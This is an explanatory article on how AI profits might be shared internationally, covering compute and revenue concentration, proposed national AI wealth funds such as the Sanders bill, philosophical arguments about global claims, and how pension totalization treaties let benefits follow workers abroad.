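# Sharing AI Wealth Across Borders: Lessons from Pension Treaties and Resource Dividends

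## What does it mean to share AI wealth across borders?

Sharing AI wealth across borders means paying people in one country out of the profits, taxes or company shares that artificial intelligence produces in another. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and politicians began to propose public funds that would hold AI shares and pay people from them. Nearly all of these proposals would pay people in only one country, although the companies sell worldwide. If AI takes over much of today's paid work, workers in countries with no large AI company to tax will lose income too.

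An AI-producing state is a country that hosts and taxes the leading AI companies or the computing capacity they depend on. The United States is the clearest example. Whether such a state owes anything to people elsewhere is a moral and political question. Paying them would also raise administrative questions, and governments have decades of experience with some of these. Pension treaties let workers who have paid into several countries' systems keep their rights when they move, and public funds pay individuals from oil, mineral and casino income.

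### Where the computers and the profits are

Computing capacity is fairly easy to count because chips appear in customs and sales records. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI separately estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

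China's share of AI computing power depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That estimate excludes smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters by location, for May 2025, put China at 15% and the United States at about three quarters. The American share is nearly the same under both methods. Stanford's AI institute counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading chips in such centres.

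Revenue is lopsided too. Epoch AI (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as those two.

So far, large profits are easier to find among the companies that sell AI equipment than among AI developers. Anthropic told investors to expect its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. The British magazine Prospect describes both companies as struggling to turn a profit while they spend investors' money on computers and energy. The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026) gives a projection that the profits of the Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix would rise from 90 trillion won to more than 600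 trillion in 2026. That is why South Korea, with no AI developer on OpenAI's scale, has its own argument about who should get the money.

Share prices reflect expected future profits. Seven American technology companies with heavy AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the index of the largest US-listed companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022, Prospect reports. Although these companies are listed in the US, anyone abroad with savings and a broker can buy their shares, and so can foreign governments. Norway's state fund holds more than $2 trillion in thousands of companies around the world. People and countries can already receive AI profits from abroad by buying shares, but only if they have money to invest.

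### The case that users will get most of the gains

Some economists expect competition to spread much of AI's wealth without any fund. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that rival models are so close in quality that no developer can charge anything near what its product is worth to customers. Most of the new value then goes to users as consumer surplus, the gap between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price. On this view, AI companies may sell enormous volumes at thin margins.

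Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who estimated that Americans gained roughly $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google recorded about $7 billion in US revenue from it that year. If that ratio of 14 to 1 held everywhere, a shopkeeper in Lagos with a cheap phone would already be receiving a share of the gains without a treaty.

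However, the estimate covers only one country and one early year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue has grown about sixteenfold since the start of 2025, and the surplus may or may not have kept pace. Surplus also differs from income, so a translator who loses her clients to AI may get excellent free software and still be unable to pay the rent.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur doubt that prices will stay low. They expect developers to move from selling access to a model towards selling finished products built on it. Customers who build their work around such a product find it hard to leave, so the developer can charge more. It is not yet clear from the evidence which view is right. The OECD finds lively competition among the makers of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products run) but structural risks elsewhere in the supply chain. In *Who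 Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) see meaningful concentration in both infrastructure and models, but are unsure whether cheap, "good enough" AI will take a large part of the market.

What there is to share depends on how competitive the AI market becomes. If competition keeps profits low, a fund that holds AI shares will pay little, and the useful thing to share across borders will be access to the tools. If a few companies keep their pricing power, the profits will be concentrated in the countries where those companies pay tax. The rest of the debate about funds and dividends mostly concerns this second possibility, which nobody can rule out and which investors are plainly betting on.

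### Funds, dividends and insurance

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state or another public body. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes its most basic function as holding and investing government savings for the present and future needs of citizens. Texas created the first one in the mid-19th century to support schools with money from public land sales. Kuwait and Kiribati followed in the 1950s, using income from oil and phosphates respectively, and Norway set up its fund in 1990.

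Norway's oil fund supports the country's welfare state rather than paying individuals directly. Alaska's fund sends each eligible resident a yearly cheque. This is a resource dividend, a cash payment to individuals from income on a shared asset such as oil, minerals or gambling rights. An AI dividend would be a similar payment from publicly held AI shares or from taxes on AI.

Under social insurance, workers and their employers pay contributions, usually a percentage of wages, which earn the worker a right to a pension or to support in sickness or unemployment. Canada's public pension fund, for instance, invests compulsory contributions from workers and employers. Because a contribution record belongs to a particular person, two countries can agree on how to treat it when she moves. A dividend requires no contribution record and goes to the members of a group, so somebody has to decide who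 belongs to that group.

That decision becomes muddled when people talk about "paying foreigners" or "global" dividends, because these phrases cover three different situations. Take an imaginary American fund and three people:

- A retired nurse from Ohio now lives in Lisbon. Paying her means paying an emigrant. The fund needs a rule that lets the payment follow her abroad.
- An Indian engineer lives and works in Seattle. Paying him means paying a foreign resident. The fund has to accept residence instead of citizenship, but the money need never leave the country.
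- A farmer in Malawi has never set foot in the United States. Paying her means recognising a claim that rests on neither citizenship nor residence nor past work.

A fund that pays citizens, including those living abroad, would cover the nurse but not the engineer. A fund that pays residents would do the reverse. Even a fund that covered both of them would leave out the farmer, who is the person most advocates of international sharing have in mind.

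### The national proposals

OpenAI published a set of policy ideas on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). They include a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. The paper deals mostly with the United States, but OpenAI says in it that the solutions "must ultimately be global" and acknowledges a risk that the gains will concentrate in a few firms like OpenAI itself. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's page presenting the ideas, calls them "intentionally early and exploratory".

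A more concrete offer surfaced three months later, when Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, covered talks about giving the government 5% of the company. According to Prospect, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. The magazine suspects a bargain, because a government that owns hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares has a reason to treat AI companies leniently.

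Anthropic has been more tentative. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national sovereign wealth funds with AI stakes among nine kinds of policy, for a future in which jobs are lost quickly, and notes that the ideas are not necessarily the company's positions. In its later policy framework, Anthropic (2026) names such funds as a candidate for the worst case, unemployment above all historical peaks, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. For now, it recommends an investment account for every American, which AI companies could help fund with shares. The framework covers the United States, but Anthropic intends its principles to be global. It also cites an International Labour Organization figure that only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection. A wider scheme would therefore have no existing benefit office through which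 to pay the rest.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a British version, a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. Britain has few AI giants to tax, so Byrne's plan relies on what the country can offer them. Data centres need electricity, grid connections and planning permission, and some AI firms also want public data or capital. When these help create private value, the fund would take a share of the gain. Byrne wants the fund partly to win public consent for AI. In a King's College London poll that Byrne cites, 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly.

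In South Korea, the money would come from ordinary taxes on chip makers. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* describes a proposal by Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, to return part of the excess tax revenue to the population as a "national dividend". Markets fell, and the president's office called the idea Kim's personal view. The Next Web reported that by July 2026 the government was instead planning a "future response fund" for industrial investment and support for younger people.

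### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The proposal with the most legal detail is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or AI models above a set size.

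A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the business. Whenever the company later issued more stock, for example to its staff, it would owe the Treasury a matching amount. A company with other lines of business would first have to separate out its AI operations. The bill also has rules to keep an American AI company within the tax system if it reorganises under a foreign parent.

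The shares would go into a fund under a new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They would vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

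The U.S. Senate bill sets yearly payments at 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. This sum is "authorized to be appropriated", so none of it would leave the fund until Congress passed a further law to spend it. No payment could require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. Sanders told reporters this but conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports his remarks and describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. However, about seven in ten Americans favoured a fund of this kind in a June 2026 survey that Schena cites.

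Critics object to the comparison with oil. Oil stays in the ground whoever owns it, but AI's value depends on private firms continuing to innovate, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. A government that takes half of today's companies may discourage people from founding or investing in new ones, or push them abroad. The size of that effect is unknown, since no country has tried a levy like this on its AI industry. Sanders, by contrast, considers AI a public resource because companies built it from the accumulated work of humanity.

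The bill's choice of recipients is rather odd given its premise. Its findings conclude that AI wealth "must benefit humanity", but its spending clause provides for "direct payments to the American people" and for a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States". Those two phrases describe different groups, and the bill never defines "the American people". The nurse in Lisbon is one of the American people but is not in the United States, while the engineer in Seattle is in the United States but is probably not one of the American people. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, offers a payment to "everyone in America", which would favour the engineer. Congress would have to choose between the two groups when it wrote the spending law.

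### Dividing $350 billion

Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion in June 2026. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year. What each person receives depends on how many people share it:

| Who receives the money | Number of people | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | 340 million | about $1,030 |
| One billion people, chosen by need | 1 billion | $350 |
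| Everyone in the world | 8.3 billion | about $42 |

The first row matches the senator's figure of more than $1,000 each. In the last row, each American gives up 96% of that payment, and everyone on Earth receives less than 12 cents a day. A critic of global sharing can fairly say that this would cost American voters a noticeable sum and change few lives. A supporter can answer that equal shares are a poor way to spend the money, and that $350 means a great deal to someone very poor. As a compromise, the United States could keep nine tenths, which would still give each resident about $926, and the remaining $35 billion would give a billion people $35 each.

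All these sums depend on share prices and dividends. If share prices halved, every payment would halve too. Dividends are the tighter limit. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than six times the combined annualised revenue, not profit, of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. Chip makers and the big technology groups would have to supply most of it.

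### Four questions for any scheme

A larger fund would ease the arithmetic but would still leave its designers with four questions.

Eligibility concerns who gets paid and whether they qualify through citizenship, residence, past work, need, or simply being a person. The Act leaves this to a later Congress. Mobility concerns whether the nurse who emigrates or the engineer who goes home can lose a payment, keep it, or receive two.

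Capture is the danger that governments, companies or organised groups divert the fund to their own purposes. People abroad have special reason to worry about it because they have no vote in the country that holds the money. Fairness between generations depends on how much of the income people alive now may spend and how much they must leave invested for those who come later.

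## Do people outside the AI-producing states have a claim to a share?

The farmer in Malawi is the hardest person to include in a national AI fund, because she is not a citizen, a resident or a former worker of the country that runs it. Philosophers have offered four main reasons to pay her anyway: people like her may have contributed to AI, they may own a stake in the resources it uses, AI may harm her, or she may be so poor that richer people ought to help. Depending on the reason, the same fund could pay her anything from nothing to more than $400 a year.

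In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone, including people outside the AI-producing states, has a right to benefit materially from technologies as important as AI. People would have to actually receive goods, services or money, not just the opportunity to buy something. Inventors and investors could still earn more than other people, but they could not claim all the gains. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would presumably have to pay.

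### Payment for contributing

The contribution argument has three premises:

1. AI companies build their models from knowledge, data, labour and minerals that people in many countries supply.
2. Everyone who contributes to a joint product should get a fair return.
3. Existing wages, prices and taxes do not give all of these people a fair return.

There is good evidence for the first premise, at least for text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. The estimate is deliberately low, assuming that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

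AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, but very little money has gone to the people who wrote the text their models are trained on. The astronomer Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, puts the total in the low billions, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books.

However, the cost of rewriting the text shows what the companies saved, which may not be what they owe. Most people who post on a forum write for its readers and lose nothing when a company copies the post. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that someone who merely benefits from a public good has no enforceable duty to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies do much more than benefit, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. A company could also say that it compensates the public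 by publishing research, but some AI research is too dangerous to publish, and research papers do little for people who lack schools or clinics.

This reply works fairly well against the companies. It is less clear whom they should repay, and there are at least three options.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that nearly everyone contributes to AI at least indirectly and that nobody can trace how much each person contributed, so the practical answer is to spread the benefits widely. But not knowing how much each person contributed is a poor reason to assume that everyone contributed equally. Young children and people in remote fishing villages may have contributed almost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that a fully universal claim may need a further premise, such as common ownership of natural resources, and they leave open whether the shares should be equal.

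Sharing AI wealth in proportion to the training data people supplied would mostly pay people in rich countries. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used place names in English captions to work out where the pictures in three large image datasets came from. The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48% of the pictures, Africa 3.8% and South America 1.8%. Countries' shares correlated closely with their GDP (0.82).

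If these percentages were used to divide the $350 billion a year that the Sanders fund might pay, people in the three English-speaking countries would get about $370 each and people in Africa about $9. Equal shares would give everyone $42. English captions exaggerate the gap, but poor countries do no better on other measures. According to *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), African and South American organisations created less than 0.2% of the training material in each of these media. That figure covers the organisations that compiled the datasets, which often did not write or record the contents.

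*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that AI supply chains rely heavily on insecure data work in the Global South, so counting labour would help poorer countries. Counting minerals would help some of them too. But somebody would have to decide how many pages of text equal an hour of labelling images or a kilogram of cobalt, and there is no obvious way to do that.

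**Paying for identifiable inputs** is the narrowest option and the closest to current practice. It favours whoever can prove ownership and hire a lawyer. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists 73 data deals, of which only six mention sharing revenue with contributors. Kandpal and Raffel note that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, let alone a way to pay that person. Miners and data workers are easier to find, but companies can answer that these workers have already received their wages. If those wages were unfair, the natural remedy is to pay them better, not to pay a dividend to their whole country.

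So contribution is a good reason for AI companies to give something back, but a weak reason to give everyone on Earth the same amount. It also makes a purely national fund hard to defend. The U.S. Senate bill would pay only Americans, although it says that AI wealth "must benefit humanity" and that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of hundreds of millions of people. If the work was stolen, a novelist in Lagos has as good a claim as an American novelist.

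Nayebi (2026) argues in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that the money a government can collect from an AI company depends on its power to tax, but that this power does not give it the only legitimate claim. Workers, users, writers, public researchers and affected communities in other countries may also have claims. The bill conflates the power to collect the money with a legitimate claim to it.

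### A stake in the world's resources

In *A Global Resources Dividend*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1999) makes a proposal that does not depend on what anyone contributed. He starts from the fact that affluent people use far more of the planet's resources than poor people do. The affluent pay for the oil they use, but the money goes to other affluent people, such as the Saudi royal family.

Pogge then borrows a test from the 17th-century philosopher John Locke. Under this test, people may take more than a proportional share only if everyone ends up better off than they would be if no one could take more. Pogge thinks the poorest people are plainly not better off, and that those who take more should therefore compensate them.

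Under the Global Resources Dividend, each country would keep control of its own resources. Saudi Arabia, for example, could leave its oil in the ground and pay nothing, but if it pumped the oil, it would pay a small part of the value into a scheme for the world's poor. Pogge compares the poor's stake to preferred stock, which gives its owner income but no vote.

The sums are modest for rich countries:

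- A starting rate of 1% of world income would have raised about $300 billion a year in the late 1990s, or $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity. By 2005, as Pogge calculated in a later version, it would have raised more than $450 billion.
- A charge of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about $50 billion of the original $300 billion. It would have added about five cents to the price of a gallon of fuel.
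- Pogge expects a much smaller charge to be enough once severe poverty has gone. Progressive Britain's *Thomas Pogge's modest proposal* (2008) mentions a figure of perhaps 0.67%.

Each country's allocation would depend on its population, its average income and its success in reducing poverty. Pogge leaves out the number of poor people, because counting them would reward governments for keeping people poor. Where a government is corrupt, the money could go straight to poor people or to aid organisations.

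AI models differ from oil in two ways that make the same charge harder to justify. People made them, and training them doesn't use up the knowledge they learn from. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but training a model on a Kenyan newspaper leaves the newspaper as readable as before. Locke's test is about whether people who take things leave enough for others, and on the face of it, an inventor adds something without taking anything away.

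Williams disputes this with the history of English common land. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners fenced off fields where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood. Williams believes AI companies are doing something similar to shared knowledge. They turn it into private wealth, and floods of low-quality AI text make it harder for volunteers and scholars to maintain what remains. People can still use the existing knowledge, but the work of maintaining it may lose its funding. This is a good reply where the damage is real, but it bases the claim on harm, and the people with the best claim are then those who maintained the shared knowledge.

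Owning an invention is less natural than it looks, though. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in 17th-century London, kept their design for obstetric forceps secret for over a century while women and babies died in difficult births. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast them with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The Chamberlens took nothing from anyone, but few people would now defend what they did. It seems wrong because they withheld something others desperately needed. This suggests that other people's claim to the forceps rested on need rather than common ownership.

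Pogge's charge does fit the natural resources that AI consumes. A country could pay it on the copper in its data centres and the carbon emissions from its power stations, as it would for any other industry. The farmer would then receive a share of the value of those resources, but none of the income from AI.

### Compensation for harm

A call-centre worker in Manila might lose her job because an American company replaces her with a voice model. She would have no say in the decision, and the savings would go to the company and its customers. If those who profit by imposing losses on others ought to compensate them, someone in the United States would owe her money.

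The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could undo development strategies based on cheap labour, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recounts. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes how robots could make low wages less important, so that multinational companies bring production home and poorer countries lose foreign investment. It also describes how machine translation and cheaper paperwork could make it easier for firms in the least developed countries to export. These effects are predictions and work in opposite directions, but a compensation fund would need a measured net loss.

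The argument also has a moral problem, because ordinary competition causes losses all the time. Electric lighting ruined candle makers, and hardly anyone thinks the makers of light bulbs owed them damages. An outsourcing firm in Manila may itself have taken business from one in Ohio. The argument works only if losses caused by AI differ morally from those caused by ordinary competition.

One such difference, according to Pogge, is that rich countries have largely written the rules of the world economy and are responsible for foreseeable poverty that other feasible rules would avoid. In his example, if there were poor people on Venus and we ignored them, we would be failing to help but not treating them unjustly, because we had no part in their troubles. People in poor countries, however, live under trade and property rules that rich countries uphold. On this view, the call-centre worker's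 complaint is about the rules that leave her with nothing when she loses her job.

That makes the claim stronger but the amount owed harder to calculate. Compensation would go to workers and countries that lose more from AI than they gain, and would stop once their losses were covered. The farmer in Malawi might get nothing, since she has no export job to lose. In the most pessimistic scenario in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), an advanced AI economy bypasses much of the Global South because it needs neither its labour nor its resources. The people bypassed would stay poor, but would find it difficult to show either that they contributed or that AI harmed them.

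### Payment according to need

People outside the AI-producing states have a claim based on need. About one person in ten worldwide lives on less than $3 a day. If everyone has a right to food, shelter, health care and education, and their own government cannot provide them, the duty to do so passes to others who can. Children do not choose where they are born, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country.

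A limited sum also does much more for people in greater need. Shared among the poorest tenth of humanity, $350 billion a year would give each person about $420, or $1.15 a day. The $3-a-day poverty line is adjusted for local prices, so a dollar from abroad usually buys more than comparing $1.15 with $3 suggests. If the United States kept nine tenths of the money, as in the compromise, each American would give up about $100 a year.

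Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base the duty to share on a fairly weak principle, that people should do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. Critics point out that advanced AI is extremely expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the expense should be judged against the size of the benefit, although some philosophers think a large sacrifice remains large however much good it does.

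It is harder to explain why AI money in particular should pay for this, since Norway's oil fund or a Swiss drug company could feed the farmer just as well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology is an unusually powerful way to improve lives, and that other rich actors are not doing their part. The first reason better supports providing access to AI than sending cash, and the second is a reason for anyone with money to give more. Need therefore creates a strong claim on rich people and rich countries in general, and the AI-producing states are prominent among them.

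The rights argument also supports a claim only until people can meet their basic needs, even if AI has made others a thousand times richer. The principle of doing great good at little cost has no such limit, although it is more compelling when people are desperate. The argument from luck at birth has no such limit either, because on that view unchosen inequality is unfair at any level of income. These two arguments are more contested, since some critics doubt that doing good is a strict duty, and many people accept that unchosen inequality is unfair but deny that anyone has to correct it.

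### Three reasons to favour fellow citizens

John Rawls, whose theory of justice supports extensive redistribution within a country, thought that countries owed each other much less. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that well-ordered societies must assist "burdened" ones, which lack the political culture, skills or resources to govern themselves decently, but only until they can do so. Rawls imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises, while the other prefers a slower life and is half as rich some decades later. He saw no reason to tax the first to benefit the second.

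AI fits this example badly because Malawi did not forgo an AI industry out of a preference for leisure. Pogge also objects that Rawls treats poverty as caused by domestic factors. Corruption, for example, can have foreign causes. Until the late 1990s, most rich countries let their companies bribe foreign officials, and some made the bribes tax-deductible. The more outside rules explain a country's poverty, the less Rawls's limit seems justified.

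In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that a state forces its members to obey laws that it makes in their name, and so must justify to them the inequalities those laws produce. Because no world government does this, he concluded that people in other countries can claim basic humanitarian help but not economic equality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that treaties, sanctions and trade rules also coerce people who cannot opt out. They do, but more loosely than a state does, which may justify a share somewhere between basic help and equality.

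David Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) argues that shared nationality gives people special duties to one another, and that nations should largely live with the results of their own decisions. It also argues that everyone in the world has a claim to a basic minimum, which outsiders may have to provide when a person's own state cannot.

Nagel and Miller would probably disagree about the nurse and the engineer from the earlier example. Nagel's reasoning gives the engineer in Seattle a strong claim because he lives under American law. Miller's reasoning gives a clearer claim to the nurse in Lisbon, who remains part of the American nation.

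Both views assume the money is the country's to spend. A mother may put her own children first when spending her salary, but not when holding money that belongs to the neighbours. If foreigners already own part of AI's gains because they helped to produce them, loyalty to fellow citizens does not justify keeping that part. The contribution argument therefore matters a great deal to supporters of global sharing, even though it cannot be used to work out how much each person should get.

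### The people who took the risk

Investors have a simpler case. They risked their money for the prospect of a return. If outsiders share the gains but not the losses, fewer people will finance the next risky technology.

This is a serious objection to a large levy, but it does not favour Americans over anyone else. Under the Senate bill, the U.S. Treasury would pay nothing for its half of the companies, so a taxpayer in Ohio has no more claim as an investor than a farmer in Malawi. A Norwegian or Kuwaiti fund that bought shares does have an investor's claim. Anyone who defends a dividend for Americans must accept that investors can lose part of their return to people who took no financial risk.

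Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that investors deserve a fair return, but note that public research, schools and power grids also made AI possible. People outside the companies may also bear risks if AI turns out to be dangerous. One reasonable compromise is to let investors keep the return that was needed to attract their money and share the rest. That amount is hard to determine in practice, because investors who lost everything are harder to see than those who did well.

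Nayebi's economic model suggests that the public share need not be overwhelming. In the model, if the government captured 14.5% of the income from AI capital, it could fund payments worth 11% of American GDP once AI made automatable tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they are today. Capturing a third would lower that requirement to 3.2 times, and further increases in the government's share would reduce it by less and less. The model does not estimate how much investment a higher levy would drive away, so it cannot determine how much investors should keep.

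### What each view would pay

| View | Who receives money | How much | The farmer in Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, equal shares | Everyone | $42 a year from a $350 billion payout | $42 |
| Contribution, in proportion | Mostly people in rich countries | About $370 in the US, Britain and Canada, by image data | About $9 |
| Contribution, identifiable inputs | Rights holders, data workers, miners | A negotiated or court-ordered price | Probably nothing |
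| Pogge's resource stake | The world's poor | At first up to 1% of world income, from all resources | A share |
| Harm | Those who lose more from AI than they gain | The size of the loss | Probably nothing |
| Need | People below a basic minimum | Enough to reach it; about $420 if the payout goes to the poorest tenth | About $420 |
| Rawls | Societies that cannot yet govern themselves decently | Until they can | Help through her country's institutions, if it qualifies |
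| Nagel | People under the state's authority | A fair share at home, humanitarian aid abroad | Aid if she is destitute |
| Miller | Fellow nationals | A fair share at home, a basic minimum abroad | The minimum, if her own state cannot provide it |
| Investment risk | Shareholders in any country | All of the return, or enough to reward the risk | Nothing unless she owns shares |

Rawls, Nagel and Miller all accept some duty towards the very poor, although they are often cited against global redistribution. They disagree with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mainly about what is owed beyond that minimum. A fund that paid only the poorest people would therefore conflict with the fewest principles. It would also have the weakest link to AI, so a government could reasonably meet the same duty with revenue from any other tax.

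## How do totalization treaties let a pension follow a worker?

A promise to pay someone is worth little if the payments stop when that person moves abroad. Governments have dealt with this problem for public pensions since the years after the Second World War. Workers earn these pensions through insurance contributions, which each country records separately, but a worker may spend part of her career or all of her retirement in another country.

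Under a totalization treaty, countries add together a worker's insured periods to decide whether a pension is due. Jackson and Cash (2018), in *Social Security Totalization Agreements*, trace these treaties to Europe's postwar labour shortages, which left many people with careers split between two countries. Western European governments began to sign bilateral treaties. The United States signed its first, with Italy, in 1973, but it took effect only in 1978 because Congress first had to pass a law allowing such agreements.

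American agreements do not need the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties. The president sends each one to Congress, and it can take effect after 60 days unless the House or the Senate passes a resolution against it. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counts 31 agreements, up from 28 in late 2018. The newest, with Romania, took effect on 1 September 2026. Mexico signed one in 2004, but the Social Security Administration's *Status of Totalization Agreements* lists no effective date for it. Some other rich countries have many more. In 2014 France had 80, and Canada, Britain and Germany each had between 50 and 57.

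### What a worker can lose without a treaty

Suppose an American company sends an American employee to a country that has no treaty with the United States. The host country charges social security contributions on her wages because she works there. The United States charges them too because, unlike most countries, it insures its citizens in many jobs abroad.

In 2026, American workers pay a Social Security tax of 6.2% on wages up to $184,500, and their employers pay the same amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Fairness Act of 2023* (2026). Together they pay $12,400 on a salary of $100,000. In some host countries, worker and employer contributions total about half of pay, which would add roughly $50,000.

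Jackson and Cash report that the treaties save American businesses and their employees about $1.5 billion a year in foreign contributions. Foreign workers in the United States and their employers save about $500 million in American contributions. These savings are the main reason businesses like the treaties. China and Austria signed an agreement on 6 November 2026, also to avoid double contributions. More than 650 Austrian companies have investments in China, according to Xinhua's *China, Austria sign social security agreement to avoid dual contributions* (2026).

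A worker can also contribute for many years and get no pension, because most countries require a minimum number of insured years. The United States normally requires ten and Romania about fifteen. Without a treaty, someone who works for eight years in the United States and twelve in Romania gets no pension from either country. Before the treaties, some workers and employers had to pay into two countries' systems at once to avoid gaps like this.

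### Which country insures the worker

People generally pay into the system of the country where they work. Under the *U.S.- Romania Social Security Agreement*, published by the Social Security Administration, an employee in Bucharest normally pays only into the Romanian system, regardless of where she lives or where her employer has its headquarters. If a firm in Bucharest hires an American locally, she starts to build a Romanian record on her first day.

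Temporary postings are the main exception. If a company in Ohio sends an employee to its Bucharest office for up to five years, she stays in the American system, and neither she nor the company pays into Romania's. Without this exception, a manager who moved every three years could retire with short contribution records in half a dozen countries.

The limit depends on how long the employer expects, when the posting begins, that it will last. The two governments can agree to extend the limit, but rarely by more than two years. The limit is shorter for Danish employees sent to the United States, who stay in the Danish system only if the posting lasts three years or less, according to the Social Security Administration's *Totalization Agreements*.

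An employer can use the exception only if it normally does substantial business in the country it sends the worker from. This makes it harder to set up a shell company wherever contributions are lowest and post people from there. The company also needs a certificate of coverage from the home country to prove that the worker is still in that country's system. KPMG warns that companies without one may face double contributions, fines or delays to work permits.

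Some jobs have no fixed place of work, so the treaty with Romania has special rules to ensure that only one of the two countries collects contributions on them. Sailors who would otherwise have to pay both countries belong to the system of the country whose flag their ship flies. Airline crews who work in both countries belong to the system of the country where the airline has its headquarters, unless they live in the other country. Self-employed people who go to work in the other country can keep their home coverage for up to five years.

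### Adding the periods together

In the United States, a worker normally needs 40 credits, or ten years of work, to qualify for a retirement pension. In 2018, each $1,320 of earnings in a year brought one credit, up to four a year, so anyone with a steady job earned all four. If a worker has at least 6 credits but fewer than 40, a treaty lets the Social Security Administration count her insured periods in the other country, and she qualifies if the total reaches 40.

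Under the treaty with Romania, the United States counts every three months of insured Romanian work as one credit. Periods that overlap with American credits do not count again, and a worker can receive no more than four credits a year in total. Romania counts each American credit as three months of insured work. The worker with eight American and twelve Romanian years has 80 credits in the American system and twenty years in the Romanian one, so she qualifies in both countries.

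Some partner countries lower their own minimum for people who have worked in the United States instead of doing this sum, as the Social Security Administration's *Overview of Totalization Benefits* (2022) explains.

A worker can apply in one country and ask for her application to count as a claim in the other. The two agencies then exchange her records directly. Each decides under its own law, and they may reach different conclusions about the same facts. If she disagrees with a decision, she can appeal in the country that made it.

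People who work in a country only briefly may still get no pension from it. The United States does not add periods for anyone with fewer than 6 credits, and Romania pays nothing for less than a year of Romanian coverage unless that coverage alone qualifies the worker for a benefit. Both rules presumably avoid the administrative cost of paying very small pensions.

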